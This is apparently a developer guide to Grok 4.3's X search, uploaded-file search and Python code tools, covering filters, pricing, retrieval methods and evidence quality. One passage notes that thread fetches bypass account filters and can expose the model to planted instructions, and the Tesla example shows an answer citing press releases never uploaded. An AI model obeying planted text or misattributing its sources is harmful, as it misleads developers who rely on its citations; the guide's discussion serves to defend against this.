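*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested how often cited pages support the claims attached to them, using research questions given to 14 models, not including Grok. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. Another language model judged whether the pages supported the claims, after people had reviewed a sample of its decisions.

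In one study, raising the limit from 2 tool calls to 150 reduced the share of claims supported by their citations from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. If Grok 4.3 behaves the same way, a high `max_turns` value could produce a fuller answer with less reliable citations. Developers who need long research runs should check a sample of claims against the cited pages at several settings before choosing one.

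## Searching posts, people and threads on X

The `x_search` tool lets Grok 4.3 search posts on X, look up accounts and read conversations. After a product recall, for example, a web search might find a news report, while an X search could find the manufacturer's announcement and customers' replies. The tool is read-only, so it can't post, reply or like anything, as Nous Research warns users of its agent.

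xAI's guide to X search uses Grok 4.7 in its examples, but Pydantic's documentation shows Grok 4.3 running X searches for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude.

### The four functions

The developer enables a single tool, and the model chooses among four functions inside it:

| Function | What it does | What xAI charges for |
|---|---|---|
| `x_keyword_search` | Finds posts by their words, sorted by "Top" or "Latest" | Posts |
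| `x_semantic_search` | Finds posts by their meaning, even if the wording differs | Posts |
| `x_user_search` | Finds accounts by name or description | Profiles |
| `x_thread_fetch` | Gets one post, the posts above it in the conversation, and its replies | Posts |

If an airline wants to find passengers stuck in Chicago after a storm, the model might search for "stranded at O'Hare". A keyword search would find a post that reads "Stranded at O'Hare since noon", but it would miss "Six hours on an airport floor in Chicago and still no plane", which contains neither "stranded" nor "O'Hare". A semantic search could find both posts because they mean much the same thing. It might also return a complaint from someone stuck in Denver, which is close in meaning but no use to the airline.

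Keyword search works better for exact text, such as a flight number or a hashtag. It also accepts X's advanced search operators, which the model writes itself to narrow a search. For example, `from:SpaceX` finds posts by SpaceX's account.

The model might use user search to find the right account before searching its posts. It needs thread fetch when a post makes no sense alone. For example, it can't interpret a reply that reads "This is false" without reading the post above it.

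Nous Research reports that complex X searches take 60 to 120 seconds, and its software waits up to three minutes for an answer.

### Filters for accounts and dates

A handle is an account's unique name on X, such as SpaceX in @SpaceX. A developer can limit the search to posts from certain accounts with `allowed_x_handles` or leave certain accounts out with `excluded_x_handles`, but a request can't contain both lists. Each list holds up to 20 handles, or 10 in Vercel's software kit.

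The settings `from_date` and `to_date` limit the search to the period from midnight UTC on `from_date` up to, but not including, midnight UTC on `to_date`. To search only 28 September 2026, a developer sets `from_date` to `2026-09-28` and `to_date` to `2026-09-29`. Because the days follow UTC, a post made at 9 p.m. Chicago time on 28 September falls on the 29th.

Dates must have the form `YYYY-MM-DD`. According to xAI, the tool doesn't apply dates in any other format, so a misformatted date could turn a search of one day into a search of all dates.

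Developers who use X search through third-party software should check how it handles these settings. Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, lists a tool that uses Grok 4.3 by default. According to its description, the tool accepts only 10 handles, takes dates with the day first, and includes the end date in the search. If it passes that end date to xAI, changing only the format, the search will miss the last day.

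#### Thread fetches ignore the filters

The account and date filters apply to every keyword and semantic search, whatever query the model writes, but not to thread fetches. If a developer allows only SpaceX's account, the model can still read replies from anyone by fetching the thread of a SpaceX post. Those replies may include false claims or instructions planted for the model.

The same gap affects dates. A researcher might set `to_date` to the day before an election to see what people expected. If the model fetches a thread from that week, it may read replies from people who already knew the result.

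xAI lists no setting that turns thread fetches off. The developer can tell the model not to use them, and can check afterwards whether it obeyed, because the response names the function behind each call.

#### When the filters match nothing

A filtered search may find no posts, perhaps because a handle is misspelled. Nous Research warns that Grok may then answer from its training data. The company's software marks an answer as "degraded" if the request had a filter but the answer has no citations. Other developers can make the same check.

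Nous Research also found that some active accounts intermittently fail to appear in X search, even when the handle is correct. An empty result is therefore weak evidence that an account said nothing about a subject.

### Images and videos in posts

By default, the model reads only the text of posts. As with web search, setting `enable_image_understanding` to true also lets it examine pictures, such as a screenshot of a letter. The `enable_video_understanding` setting, which web search lacks, lets it examine videos.

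Grok 4.3 doesn't accept video files directly from developers, but X search gives it access to video. The tool listed by Glama offers video analysis with Grok 4.3 as its default model, which suggests that the feature isn't limited to newer models.

xAI's *Pricing* lists no fee for opening an image or video, but xAI charges for the image tokens the model uses to process it. Since xAI counts video in image tokens, the model probably receives a series of still pictures. xAI doesn't mention sound. A developer who needs to know what someone said in a clip should test this first.

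### What an X search costs

Until 21 September 2026, xAI charged $5 per 1,000 successful X search calls, however many posts each call returned. It now charges $10 per 1,000 user profiles and $5 per 1,000 posts, so one post costs as much as a call used to.

xAI's guide includes a sample usage record for a request with two X search calls, which fetched 44 posts and 3 profiles:

| | Quantity | Rate | Charge |
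|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 44 | $0.005 each | $0.22 |
| Profiles | 3 | $0.01 each | $0.03 |
| **Total under the current rule** | | | **$0.25** |
| Total under the earlier rule | 2 calls | $0.005 each | $0.01 |

The same request now costs 25 times as much. An app that made 10,000 such requests a month would pay $2,500 instead of $100, plus token charges.

xAI doesn't explain the change, but the new rates match what X charges developers who buy posts and profiles directly. Under the earlier rule, a developer could have Grok read 44 posts for a cent or less, while X charged 22 cents for the same posts. The new rule closes that gap.

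#### Why the count can be higher than expected

The post count includes the search results, any post that a result quotes or replies to, and every post in a fetched thread. xAI doesn't give a maximum number of posts for one thread, so fetching a long one could be expensive. A fetch that returned 200 posts would cost $1.

xAI charges for every post a call returns, even if an earlier call returned the same post. If the model finds a post by keyword, finds it again by meaning and then fetches its thread, the developer pays for that post three times. This could happen often, because a model doing a thorough search tends to look for the same thing in several ways.

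#### How to limit the cost

xAI suggests narrowing the accounts and dates, and setting a low `max_turns` to allow fewer rounds of searching. In its example, the model looks for SpaceX's posts about the Starship rocket in September 2026, with one allowed account, a one-month range and a limit of two turns. It fetched 19 posts, which cost 9.5 cents.

None of these settings caps the number of posts. The model can run several searches in one turn, and a single search can return many results. A developer can ask in the prompt for fewer searches, but the model may not comply.

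The Responses API returns the totals as `x_posts_fetched` and `x_users_fetched`. In streaming mode, the final totals arrive at the end of the response, too late to stop an expensive request. A program can still keep a running total across requests and turn off X search when that total reaches a daily budget.

### Buying posts directly from X

X sells access to its posts through its own API. A developer's program sends that API a search and receives the matching posts, but no model chooses the queries or writes an answer.

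| | X search with Grok 4.3 | X's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A written answer with links | The posts themselves |
| Price per post | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Price per profile | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Same post fetched twice in a day | Charged twice | Usually charged once |
| Tokens | Charged | None |
| Earliest posts | Not stated | 2006 |
| Monthly limit on posts | None listed | 3 million without an Enterprise plan |

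The prices for X's API come from X's July 2026 documentation. A guide by the software vendor Xpoz (2026), updated in October, gives the same figures. X returns part of what developers spend on its API as credit for xAI's API. The share rises to 20% for those who spend at least $1,000 in a billing period.

X's API is the better choice when completeness matters. A program can request pages of results until it has every match, while Grok reads only what its searches return and determines when to stop searching. Reading 10,000 posts about a product costs $50 through either route, but if only a count is needed, X's API can return the number of matching posts for half a cent or a cent per request.

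Grok is more useful when the question needs interpretation, such as why customers dislike an update. Nous Research recommends using both tools, first finding relevant posts with X search and then reading the exact posts through X's API.

X's terms may also affect the choice. The company intends its pay-per-use service for hobbyists, prototypes and apps with few users, as Duong explains in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026). Commercial uses still require an Enterprise plan.

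### What posts on X can show

X's main advantage is speed. A passenger can post about a closed runway before any news site reports it. But xAI doesn't publish how long a new post takes to appear in its search, and Nous Research noticed missing accounts, which suggests that coverage isn't always complete.

Posts are also first-hand evidence of what their authors said. Musk's post about the name SpaceXSI, for example, is a better source for his wording than any report about it. A search limited to the author's account can find such a statement, but can't establish that it is true or that the author will keep any promise in it.

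Grok's access to X is convenient but no longer exclusive. In Pydantic's library, X search works only with xAI's models, so an agent running on another model has to pass the search to Grok. But X also runs an MCP server that lets other companies' agents read posts through X's paid API. Releasebot's *X Release Notes* (2026) records that X added a read-only mode to this server on 10 November.

#### A test on X itself

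*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides the best evidence that X search can support useful work. Li and Bakker built a system that wrote Community Notes, the short corrections that X users propose for misleading posts and other users rate. Grok 4 Fast, an earlier xAI model, gathered evidence with web search and X search. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether a note was necessary and, if so, wrote it.

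Between November 2025 and January 2026 the system published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes by people, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, and raters more often credited them with good sources. The ratings measure how helpful people found the notes, not how accurate the notes were. The study also can't separate the contribution of X search from the contributions of web search and GPT-5-mini's writing.

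The system could search X, but it mostly relied on outside sources to support its corrections, citing Reuters and Wikipedia most often. Only 4.2% of the AI notes cited X, compared with 18.7% of the human notes.

The system also took some posts too literally. Raters who criticised a note marked it as unnecessary more often when AI had written it (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the original post was a joke or an opinion. This happened even though the search step was designed to account for the post's author and the audience's reactions. An app that collects customer complaints could also take sarcasm literally.

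#### Who uses X

X users don't represent the public. HispanicAd's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2025) reports that 12% of American adults regularly got news on X, compared with 38% on Facebook, in an August 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center. The share for X was 21% among people aged 18 to 29 and 5% among those 65 and over.

Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) shows that, of the people who regularly got news on X, 67% were men, 56% were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 42% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The people who post about a given subject may differ from the public even more than these news consumers do.

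The mismatch can make posts less useful for predictions. Akimitsu and Hounyo (2026), in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?*, studied English-language posts about companies listed on American stock exchanges from 2018 to 2024. They measured how much the mood of the posts about each company swung from day to day, and checked whether larger swings preceded larger losses on its shares in the next quarter. The pattern held in 78% of quarters for American companies, but in only 48% for foreign companies.

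Akimitsu and Hounyo's explanation is that the investors who know a foreign company best are mostly in its home country and post less in English. They inferred this from a model and didn't identify the people behind the posts. Still, the result is a good reason to search in the local language when asking Grok about a foreign company.

An answer about "what people think" is best read as a summary of some posts on X. A survey is better for measuring public opinion.

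#### False posts

Many users doubt what they read on X and ask an AI model to check it. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites Renault and colleagues, who counted 1,555,275 such requests in English to the Grok and Perplexity accounts between February and September 2025.

Renault and colleagues also compared Grok 3's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). *Asking Grok* (2026) cites Renault and colleagues for a figure of about 54%, possibly from another version of the study, and leaves out the rate of agreement among the fact-checkers.

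The result shows that many doubtful posts have no verdict that experts would all accept. It doesn't show that Grok 3 was accurate, since agreeing with one fact-checker often meant disagreeing with another. For posts without an agreed verdict, a developer would do better to ask Grok 4.3 for the evidence and the disagreement than for a "true" or "false".

Community Notes don't solve the problem, because a post without a note may be false but uncorrected. *Fact-check?* also cites research by Bobek and colleagues, who found little overlap between the posts people asked Grok about and the posts that received notes.

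#### Automated accounts

Many similar posts can come from a few people. *Just in Plain Sight* (2025) examined a campaign on X that advertised child sexual abuse material. Of the accounts involved, 45.2% were automated, and these published 99.4% of the posts. They averaged 306 posts each, compared with two for the other accounts.

This was an extreme case, so it doesn't indicate how much of X is automated, but it shows why the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people hold a view. Ignoring new accounts wouldn't have solved the problem, because accounts more than a year old published about 88% of the automated posts. If Grok reports that "many users" are complaining, a developer should check how many separate accounts it found and whether their posts share the same wording.

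#### The owner's influence

Musk controls both X and xAI, so he has influence over the platform, the search tool and the model that interprets the results. There is evidence of a political tilt in how X selects posts for users' feeds, but it does not cover X search.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users to a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed in the summer of 2023. The main analysis covers 4,965 people. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts by traditional news organisations. People who had previously used the chronological feed and switched to the algorithmic one for about seven weeks moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events.

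The experiment doesn't show that Musk caused the tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before he bought the company.

It also doesn't show that X search has the same tilt. xAI doesn't explain how "Top" ranks posts. If the ranking depends on likes and replies, posts that the feed promotes would also rank higher in search. A developer can ask the model to sort by "Latest" instead, though the newest posts may include more spam. For questions about Musk or his companies, it makes sense to enable web search as well and ask for sources that he doesn't control.

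## Searching uploaded files

A developer can upload a company's contracts, manuals or internal reports to xAI, and Grok 4.3 then searches them on xAI's servers. Web search and X search can't find these files.

Grok 4.3's context window holds a million tokens, so a short document can go directly into the prompt, but a large archive doesn't fit. xAI lets developers store up to 100 GB in collections. As plain text, at roughly four characters a token, that would be about 25 billion tokens, or 25,000 full context windows. The model therefore has to find the relevant passages first and read only those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

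### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Suppose a company uploads its staff handbook, and an employee asks how much time off new parents get. The process has six steps:

1. xAI's servers parse the file, which means extracting its text. According to xAI's *Grok Collections API* (2025), the parser can read text in scanned images and keeps structure such as the layout of a PDF or the hierarchy of a spreadsheet table.
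2. The servers split the text into chunks, passages short enough to search and read separately. The handbook's rules on parental leave might form one chunk.
3. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning.
4. The servers store the embeddings in an index, which lets them find close matches without going through every file again.
5. When the employee asks the question, Grok writes a search query, and the servers retrieve the chunks that match it best.
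6. Grok reads those chunks and writes the answer.

The first four steps happen once for each file, and the last two happen for every question. Google's *File search* describes much the same sequence for its Gemini models. In the simplest form of RAG, a program searches once and passes the results to the model. Grok can search again with a different query if the first results don't answer the question.

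According to xAI's *Collection Management*, each document has a status such as "processing", "processed" or "failed". Indexing takes time, so a program should wait for "processed" before running a search, which may otherwise miss the file. Developers can also have xAI rebuild the index for a single document.

Chunking can separate a number from the words that explain it. xAI's *Search in Collections*, the technical reference for searching without a model, has a sample query for last quarter's revenue. The sample result begins mid-sentence and breaks off mid-word. It is about deferred revenue, which is money a company has received for things it hasn't delivered yet. The $944 million it gives for the first six months of 2025 is only the part of the earlier deferred balance that the company had since counted as revenue. A model could mistakenly report it as the company's sales.

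### Attachments and collections

xAI offers two ways to make a file searchable. A developer can attach it to a message, which suits questions about a few documents in one conversation. For a large set of files that many people will search over months, a collection works better.

| | Attached file | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `attachment_search` | `collections_search` in the xAI SDK, `file_search` in the Responses API |
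| How to turn it on | Attach a file, and xAI adds the tool automatically | Name the tool and the collection in the request |
| Largest file | 512 MB | 100 MB |
| Overall limit | None listed | 100,000 files and 100 GB |
| Label in the Responses API | `custom_tool_call`, with an identifier that starts with `as_` | `file_search_call` |

The attachment limit has grown since Grok 4.3 came out, from 50 MB in xAI's *Upload* (28 April 2026) to 512 MB in xAI's *Managing Files* (10 October). The collection limits come from xAI's *Collections*, and a copy in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/developers/files/collections.md* (2026) shows them unchanged on 28 June. xAI may have raised them since, and it invites customers who need more space to ask for it.

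#### Attaching a file

A developer can attach a public file by giving its web address, or upload a private file to xAI and put the file's identifier in the message. xAI's *Chat with Files* includes an example in which a project's timeline, budget and team list are attached as three documents. A single question covers the project's start date, cost and team size, so the model has to search all three.

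The attachment stays available for follow-up questions if the program continues the stored conversation. xAI keeps uploaded files on its servers until the developer deletes them or they reach an optional expiry time, which the developer can set to between one hour and 30 days. After a file expires, the program can't attach it again without a new upload.

xAI's *Files* gives Grok 4.20, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 as examples of models that can search attachments and leaves out Grok 4.3. The omission probably means nothing. The actual condition is that the model supports agentic tool calling, which Grok 4.3 does, and VentureBeat listed search over attached files among its tools at launch.

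#### Creating a collection

A collection takes more preparation. Developers can create one in xAI's web console or through the API. According to xAI's *Using Collections via API*, a program needs a separate management key with permission to add files. The program uploads each file, then adds it to the collection. One file can belong to several collections, so a company could put its security policy in both the engineering and the legal collection.

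In the console, developers can choose whether xAI generates embeddings when they upload a document. xAI's *Using Collections in Console* recommends leaving this on. Without embeddings, xAI could not compare meanings.

Collections accept PDFs, web pages, code, e-books, emails saved from Outlook, and Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, along with any UTF-8 text file. xAI says its file system works best with documents that have clear sections and headings.

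xAI's changelog dates the Collections API to 15 August 2025, nearly three months before the collections search tool.

### Keyword, semantic and hybrid search

For uploaded files, xAI offers the same keyword and semantic methods as in X search, plus hybrid search, which combines the results of both. Hybrid search is the default, and xAI recommends it for most uses, although it is slightly slower.

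| Search | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Account numbers, dates, product codes, exact amounts | Misses passages that use different words |
| Semantic | General questions in everyday language | Less precise with exact terms |
| Hybrid | Most questions | Takes slightly longer |

In semantic search, the embedding model that processed the files also turns the query into numbers. The servers then measure how close the query is to each chunk. One common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

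cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow and multiplies the two arrows' lengths. The fraction equals 1 when the arrows point in the same direction.

This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose the query "parental leave" has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), a chunk on "time off for new parents" has (0.8, 0.3), and a chunk on parking permits has (0.1, 0.9). The query's similarity is 0.99 to the chunk about new parents and 0.32 to the chunk about parking, so the search returns the chunk about new parents first.

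xAI's reference lists cosine similarity and one alternative, L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between two embeddings.

#### Reciprocal rank fusion

Hybrid search produces two ranked lists that the system has to merge. Adding the scores doesn't work well because, as *Tuning Reciprocal Rank Fusion in Agent Retrieval* explains, keyword and semantic scores use different scales, and the range of scores can shift whenever the documents change.

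Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by ignoring the scores and using only each passage's position in each list:

score(*d*) = Σ 1 / (*k* + rank(*d*))

Here *d* is a passage, rank(*d*) is its position in one list, counting from 1, and *k* is a constant. Σ sums the results from all the lists. A list that doesn't include the passage adds nothing to its score.

Suppose an employee searches for "hotel limit", and the collection has three relevant-looking passages:

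- A: "Hotel car park: height limit 2 metres. The hotel enforces this limit."
- B: "The hotel limit is $180 a night."
- C: "In London, staff may claim $250 for a room, above the usual limit."

Keyword search puts A first because it repeats both words. Semantic search puts B first and C second, and leaves A out of its list because a car park has little to do with expenses. With *k* = 60, the scores are:

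| Passage | Keyword rank | Semantic rank | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 | 0.0325 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 | 0.0320 |
| A | 1 | None | 1/61 | 0.0164 |

The car park notice drops from first place to last. C scores nearly twice as high as A because it appears in both lists, even though neither search ranked it first.

The constant *k* controls how much a first-place ranking counts. Elastic, which makes search software, notes that a higher value gives lower-ranked documents more influence. With *k* = 1, A would score 0.50 and C 0.58, so their scores would be much closer.

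xAI supports reciprocal rank fusion, but its search reference doesn't give the constant. Docs.rs' *xai-openapi 0.1.1*, the documentation for another developer's code library for xAI's API, gives a default of 60. This is plausible. LeanLucene's *Reciprocal rank fusion* gives 60 as the value in the original paper on the method, and Elastic uses it too.

The library also lists a weight for each search, with a default of 0.5. Mistral AI uses the same kind of weighting in its search software, where the weight replaces the 1 at the top of the fraction. Equal weights of 0.5 halve every score in the example but leave the order unchanged. A developer whose users mostly search for part numbers could give keyword search a higher weight.

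xAI's sample result about deferred revenue has a score of 1.14. With *k* = 60, the formula's highest possible score from two lists is 0.033, so the 1.14 must come from another scoring method. The scores developers receive may not follow the formula either.

#### Reranking

xAI also offers a reranker, a model that scores each retrieved passage for how well it fits the query and then puts the passages in a new order. It can use more information than rank fusion, which doesn't look at the text at all. In the hotel example, a reranker might put C above B if the employee had asked about London.

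According to Docs.rs, developers using hybrid search can choose between rank fusion and a reranker model, and can give the reranker written instructions, such as to prefer signed contracts over drafts. Searches of several collections that use only keywords or only meaning always use a reranker.

Another setting, `search_multiplier`, makes the first search retrieve more passages than the developer asked for. With a limit of 10 and a multiplier of 5, the system would collect 50 candidates and keep the best 10. This helps if the right passage tends to come 20th or 30th in the first search, but a reranker can't recover a passage that the first search missed altogether.

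### Metadata fields

Metadata fields are labels that a developer attaches to documents, such as author, year or department. xAI's *Metadata Fields* describes three options for each field:

- `required` makes xAI reject a document that lacks the field.
- `unique` allows only one document in the collection for each value.
- `inject_into_chunk` adds the field's value to the start of every chunk before embedding.

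The third option can restore some of the context that chunking removes. A chunk that reads "Revenue rose 12% over the previous quarter" doesn't identify the company or the quarter. If the document's title is "Acme results, Q3 2025" and the developer injects it, the search can distinguish this chunk from similar ones in other reports.

The `unique` option suits a field like a contract number better than a year. xAI's sample collection of research papers applies it to the year, so the collection could hold only one paper from each year.

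Metadata also lets users filter searches. The filter `author="Sandra Kim" AND year>=2020` restricts a search to Sandra Kim's documents from 2020 or later. Filters must match text exactly, with no wildcards. A filter on a field that doesn't exist returns no results, so a misspelled field name could make it seem that no documents match.

xAI's filters also treat OR differently from most programming languages. The filter `department="Engineering" AND status="active" OR status="pending"` finds engineering documents that are active or pending. In Python or SQL, the same logic would also return pending documents from every other department. Parentheses remove the doubt.

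xAI documents filters for direct searches, where a developer's program queries the collection without a model. Its guide to the collections tool doesn't mention them. If Grok must search only current contracts, the developer can put them in a separate collection, or run a filtered search first and include the results in the prompt.

### How the model searched Tesla's filings

The sample run on Tesla's production figures comes from xAI's *Collections Search Tool*. The developer uploads two files, `tesla-10-K-2024.pdf` and `tesla-10-Q-2024.pdf`, and waits for xAI to process them. A 10-K is an American company's annual report to the financial regulator, and a 10-Q is a quarterly one. The model has to work out how many vehicles Tesla produced in 2024 and 2025. The answer gives the current date as 13 November 2025, so a model earlier than Grok 4.3 must have written it.

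The model searched 13 times:

| Search | What the model looked for | Passages requested |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Total production in 2024, in two wordings | 10, then 5 |
| 3 | Vehicles produced in the first three quarters of 2025 | 5 |
| 4–5 | "Production and deliveries" in 2024, then 2025 | 10 each |
| 6–7 | The full-year total for 2024, in two wordings | 5 each |
| 8 | Production and deliveries in the fourth quarter of 2024 | 5 |
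| 9–12 | Production in each quarter of 2024 | 3 each |
| 13 | Production in the first nine months of 2024 | 5 |

The model started with broad queries and moved to narrower ones. In the sixth search it added "consumer vehicles", a term it had probably picked up from an earlier result. It seems to have run the four quarterly searches in a single turn, because the reasoning token count didn't change between them.

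Many of the queries are near-duplicates, though. The only difference between the first two is "vehicle production" versus "vehicles produced", which semantic search should treat as almost the same. Repeated searches add to the cost and can be a sign that the files don't contain the needed information.

The final answer gives 1,773,443 vehicles for 2024, with a figure for each quarter, and about 1,220,000 for the first three quarters of 2025, for a total of 2,993,443. The arithmetic is correct, but the exact total is misleading because the 2025 figure is rounded. "About 2.99 million" would be better. The answer includes a note that figures for the last quarter of 2025 weren't available yet.

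#### Can a reader check the figures?

The sample answer comes with two citations, one for each uploaded file. Each is an address that starts with `collections://` and contains the collection and file IDs, but no page number, passage or readable file name. The answer also has no links next to individual figures, and the inline citation examples in xAI's citation guide cover only web pages and X posts.

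How far this helps depends on the figure:

- The total for 2024 is easy to check. A reader would expect it in the annual report and can search that file for "1,773,443".
- The four quarterly figures are harder. One annual and one quarterly report wouldn't normally list all four quarters separately. The answer attributes them partly to "press releases referenced in the collections", but the developer hadn't uploaded any press releases. The model may have remembered the figures from its training data.
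- The figure for 2025 has a conflicting source. The answer quotes a quarterly report from the third quarter of 2025, but the name of the uploaded file says 2024. Either the developer gave the file the wrong name or the model gave the wrong source.

xAI comments that all the information in the answer is grounded in the uploaded documents, but the citations show only that the searches reached both files. A reader could have guessed that, since the collection contained only two.

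A citation to a whole file is enough for a two-page memo, but with an annual report of more than a hundred pages, the reader still has to find the relevant passage. By comparison, Anthropic includes page numbers when Claude cites a PDF.

#### Finding the passage behind a figure

Searching the collection directly gives much better evidence. The search returns up to 10 chunks by default, each with its text, file identifier and usually a page number. A developer could run a keyword search for "459,445", the answer's figure for the last quarter of 2024. If a chunk contains it, the developer can open that page and read the figure in context. If none does, the number may have come from outside the files, or the parser may have misread a table.

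When a chunk spans two pages, xAI gives the number of the page that holds most of it, so the number is approximate. Single-page documents have the page number 0.

The developer can also use the `include` values for collections search to request the passages that the model received. *Interface XAIResponsesOutputFileSearchCall*, a page in the documentation for the AI code library LangChain, lists these results as optional, so a program shouldn't assume that they are always present. If the developer saves them with the answer, a later reader can check the answer against them.

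With the passages saved, the developer can automate part of the checking by telling the model to quote the sentence that supports each figure and having the program confirm that the sentence appears in one of the passages. This would catch an invented quotation but not a real sentence about the wrong year.

#### Adding web search

In a second example, xAI asks what market analysts think of the production figures in the Tesla files. The model searches the collection twice and then the web twice. xAI says such an answer cites files with `collections://` addresses and web sources with ordinary web addresses, so a reader can see which sources were private.

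In this example, the model's first web query is identical to its second query in the collection. Reusing the query is harmless when it concerns a listed company's production figures, but with confidential files it could put a client's name or a secret project into a web search.

### xAI's retrieval benchmark

On 22 December 2025, xAI published test results that compared its collections with similar services from Google and OpenAI. Each company's search ran with its own model:

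| Task | xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 93.0 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| Legal | 73.9 | 74.5 | 71.2 |
| Coding | 86 | 85 | 81 |

The finance questions involved tables and numbers in documents such as company filings. The legal test had 128 questions about commercial contracts, and many of these questions required the model to combine several passages. For coding, xAI used 232 questions from the DeepCodeBench dataset. They covered eight software projects with 8,000 files in total.

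The only large lead is in finance, which is also the result outsiders can't check, because xAI used an internal dataset. xAI doesn't say how many questions it used or how it chose them. A company that builds both a search system and its test may, even unintentionally, choose the kinds of documents its system handles well.

xAI and Google score almost the same on the other two tasks, and the differences could easily be due to chance. Google leads by less than one question out of 128 on the legal test, and xAI leads by about two out of 232 on coding.

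It is unclear whether the finance and legal scores measure correct answers or only retrieval of the right documents, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer. xAI's summary labels the finance, legal and coding scores as accuracy, but its more detailed results use "retrieval score" for finance and law and describe only the coding test as measuring the final answer.

Gemini doesn't show which files its search retrieved, so for the comparison with Google, xAI counted the files that Gemini cited in its answers. If Gemini found the right file but didn't cite it, Google's system would lose credit for a successful search. xAI discloses this method in a footnote, but readers can't tell how much of the seven-point gap in finance it accounts for.

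The test changed both the search system and the model, so it can't show which one made the difference. It also predates Grok 4.3 by four months. A newer model might write better queries or stop searching sooner, even with the same index.

Developers can test file search on their own documents. They could write 50 questions, note the page that answers each one, and run the questions through direct search to see how often the right page comes back, then put the same questions to Grok 4.3. If search returns the right page but Grok's answer is wrong, a higher reasoning setting or a clearer prompt may help. When the page doesn't come back, a better first step is to try another search mode, a reranker or more informative metadata.

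## Running Python code and producing documents

If the developer enables code execution, Grok 4.3 can write and run a Python program, for example to add up last year's sales figures after finding them with file search.

### Why the model should calculate with code

A language model writes numbers the way it writes words, by predicting one token after another. This is good enough for simple arithmetic. In a sample response in xAI's technical reference, the model uses 110 reasoning tokens to calculate 101 × 3 without a tool, adding 100 × 3 and 1 × 3 to get 303.

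Longer calculations give the model more chances to make a mistake, but Python computes large whole numbers exactly. In July 2026, APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, asked Grok to calculate 2 to the power of 100, which has 31 digits. Grok ran `print(2 ** 100)` and returned the exact value in about six seconds.

Code also processes every row of a table. A model that reads 9,000 sales records may overlook some, while a program that adds up the column includes them all. The developer can read the program or run it again to check the total.

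One sample prompt in xAI's *Code Execution Tool* asks for the compound interest on $10,000 at 5% a year over ten years. The model might try to work out the answer, $6,288.95, by reasoning alone, even if the developer has enabled code execution. To prevent this, the developer can make code execution the only enabled tool and set `tool_choice` to `required`. The `code_interpreter_calls` counter in the response shows whether a program ran.

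### The sandbox

The code tool, named `code_interpreter` in the Responses API, runs programs in a Python sandbox with several restrictions:

| | What xAI documents | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Most popular packages, including NumPy, Pandas, Matplotlib and SciPy | There is no full list, so test any less common package |
| Network | No access to outside networks | A program can't download data or call another service |
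| Files | Limited access | A program can read attached files, but xAI describes no way to download a file it saves |
| Running time | Complex programs may hit a limit | xAI gives no figure, so test long jobs first |
| Memory | Large datasets may hit a limit | xAI gives no figure here either |
| Storage | Nothing carries over from one request to the next | Each request starts with an empty sandbox |

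xAI dates its guide 5 February 2026, almost three months before Grok 4.3 came out, although the sample code names Grok 4.7. The restrictions probably belong to the tool and apply whichever model writes the code.

Because the sandbox has no network access, the model has to bring in data from elsewhere. For example, it can find exchange rates with web search and write them into its program. If it copies a digit wrongly, Python will calculate with the wrong rate without raising an error.

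Attaching a file avoids most of this copying because the program can read the file directly. In an example from xAI's guide to chatting with files, the developer attaches `sales-data.csv` and turns on the code tool. The model then writes a program that calculates total revenue per product, average units sold per region, and the combination of product and region with the highest revenue.

xAI recommends telling the model exactly what to calculate and how the data is laid out. It also suggests a temperature between 0 and 0.3 for mathematical work. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each token.

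### Building on earlier work in a follow-up request

xAI's guide shows how a conversation can continue even though the sandbox keeps nothing. In the first request, the developer gives the model sales figures for four quarters (120,000, 135,000, 98,000 and 156,000) and asks for trends, growth rates and a statistical summary. The second request contains no figures, only the instruction "Now predict Q1 next year using linear regression".

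The second request continues the stored conversation, so the model still has the sales figures and the earlier results. But the first program's variables no longer exist, so the model has to write the four figures into a new program. A straight line fitted to those figures predicts 145,000 for the next quarter.

Retyping four numbers is easy, but a follow-up is harder if the first program ran a long simulation and printed only the average, because the individual results are gone. A developer who expects more questions should tell the model to print any results it may need later. If the data came from an attached file, a new program can load the file again.

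xAI doesn't explain whether variables survive between two programs that the model runs within one request. It describes all computations as "stateless", so it is safer to assume that they don't.

### A worked example: comparing two groups

Another of xAI's sample prompts asks the model to perform a t-test on two groups and interpret the result. Group A contains 23, 25, 28 and 30, and group B contains 20, 22, 24 and 26. A t-test checks whether the difference between two averages is large compared with the spread of the values. The standard version works like this:

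1. The averages are 26.5 and 23, so the difference is 3.5.
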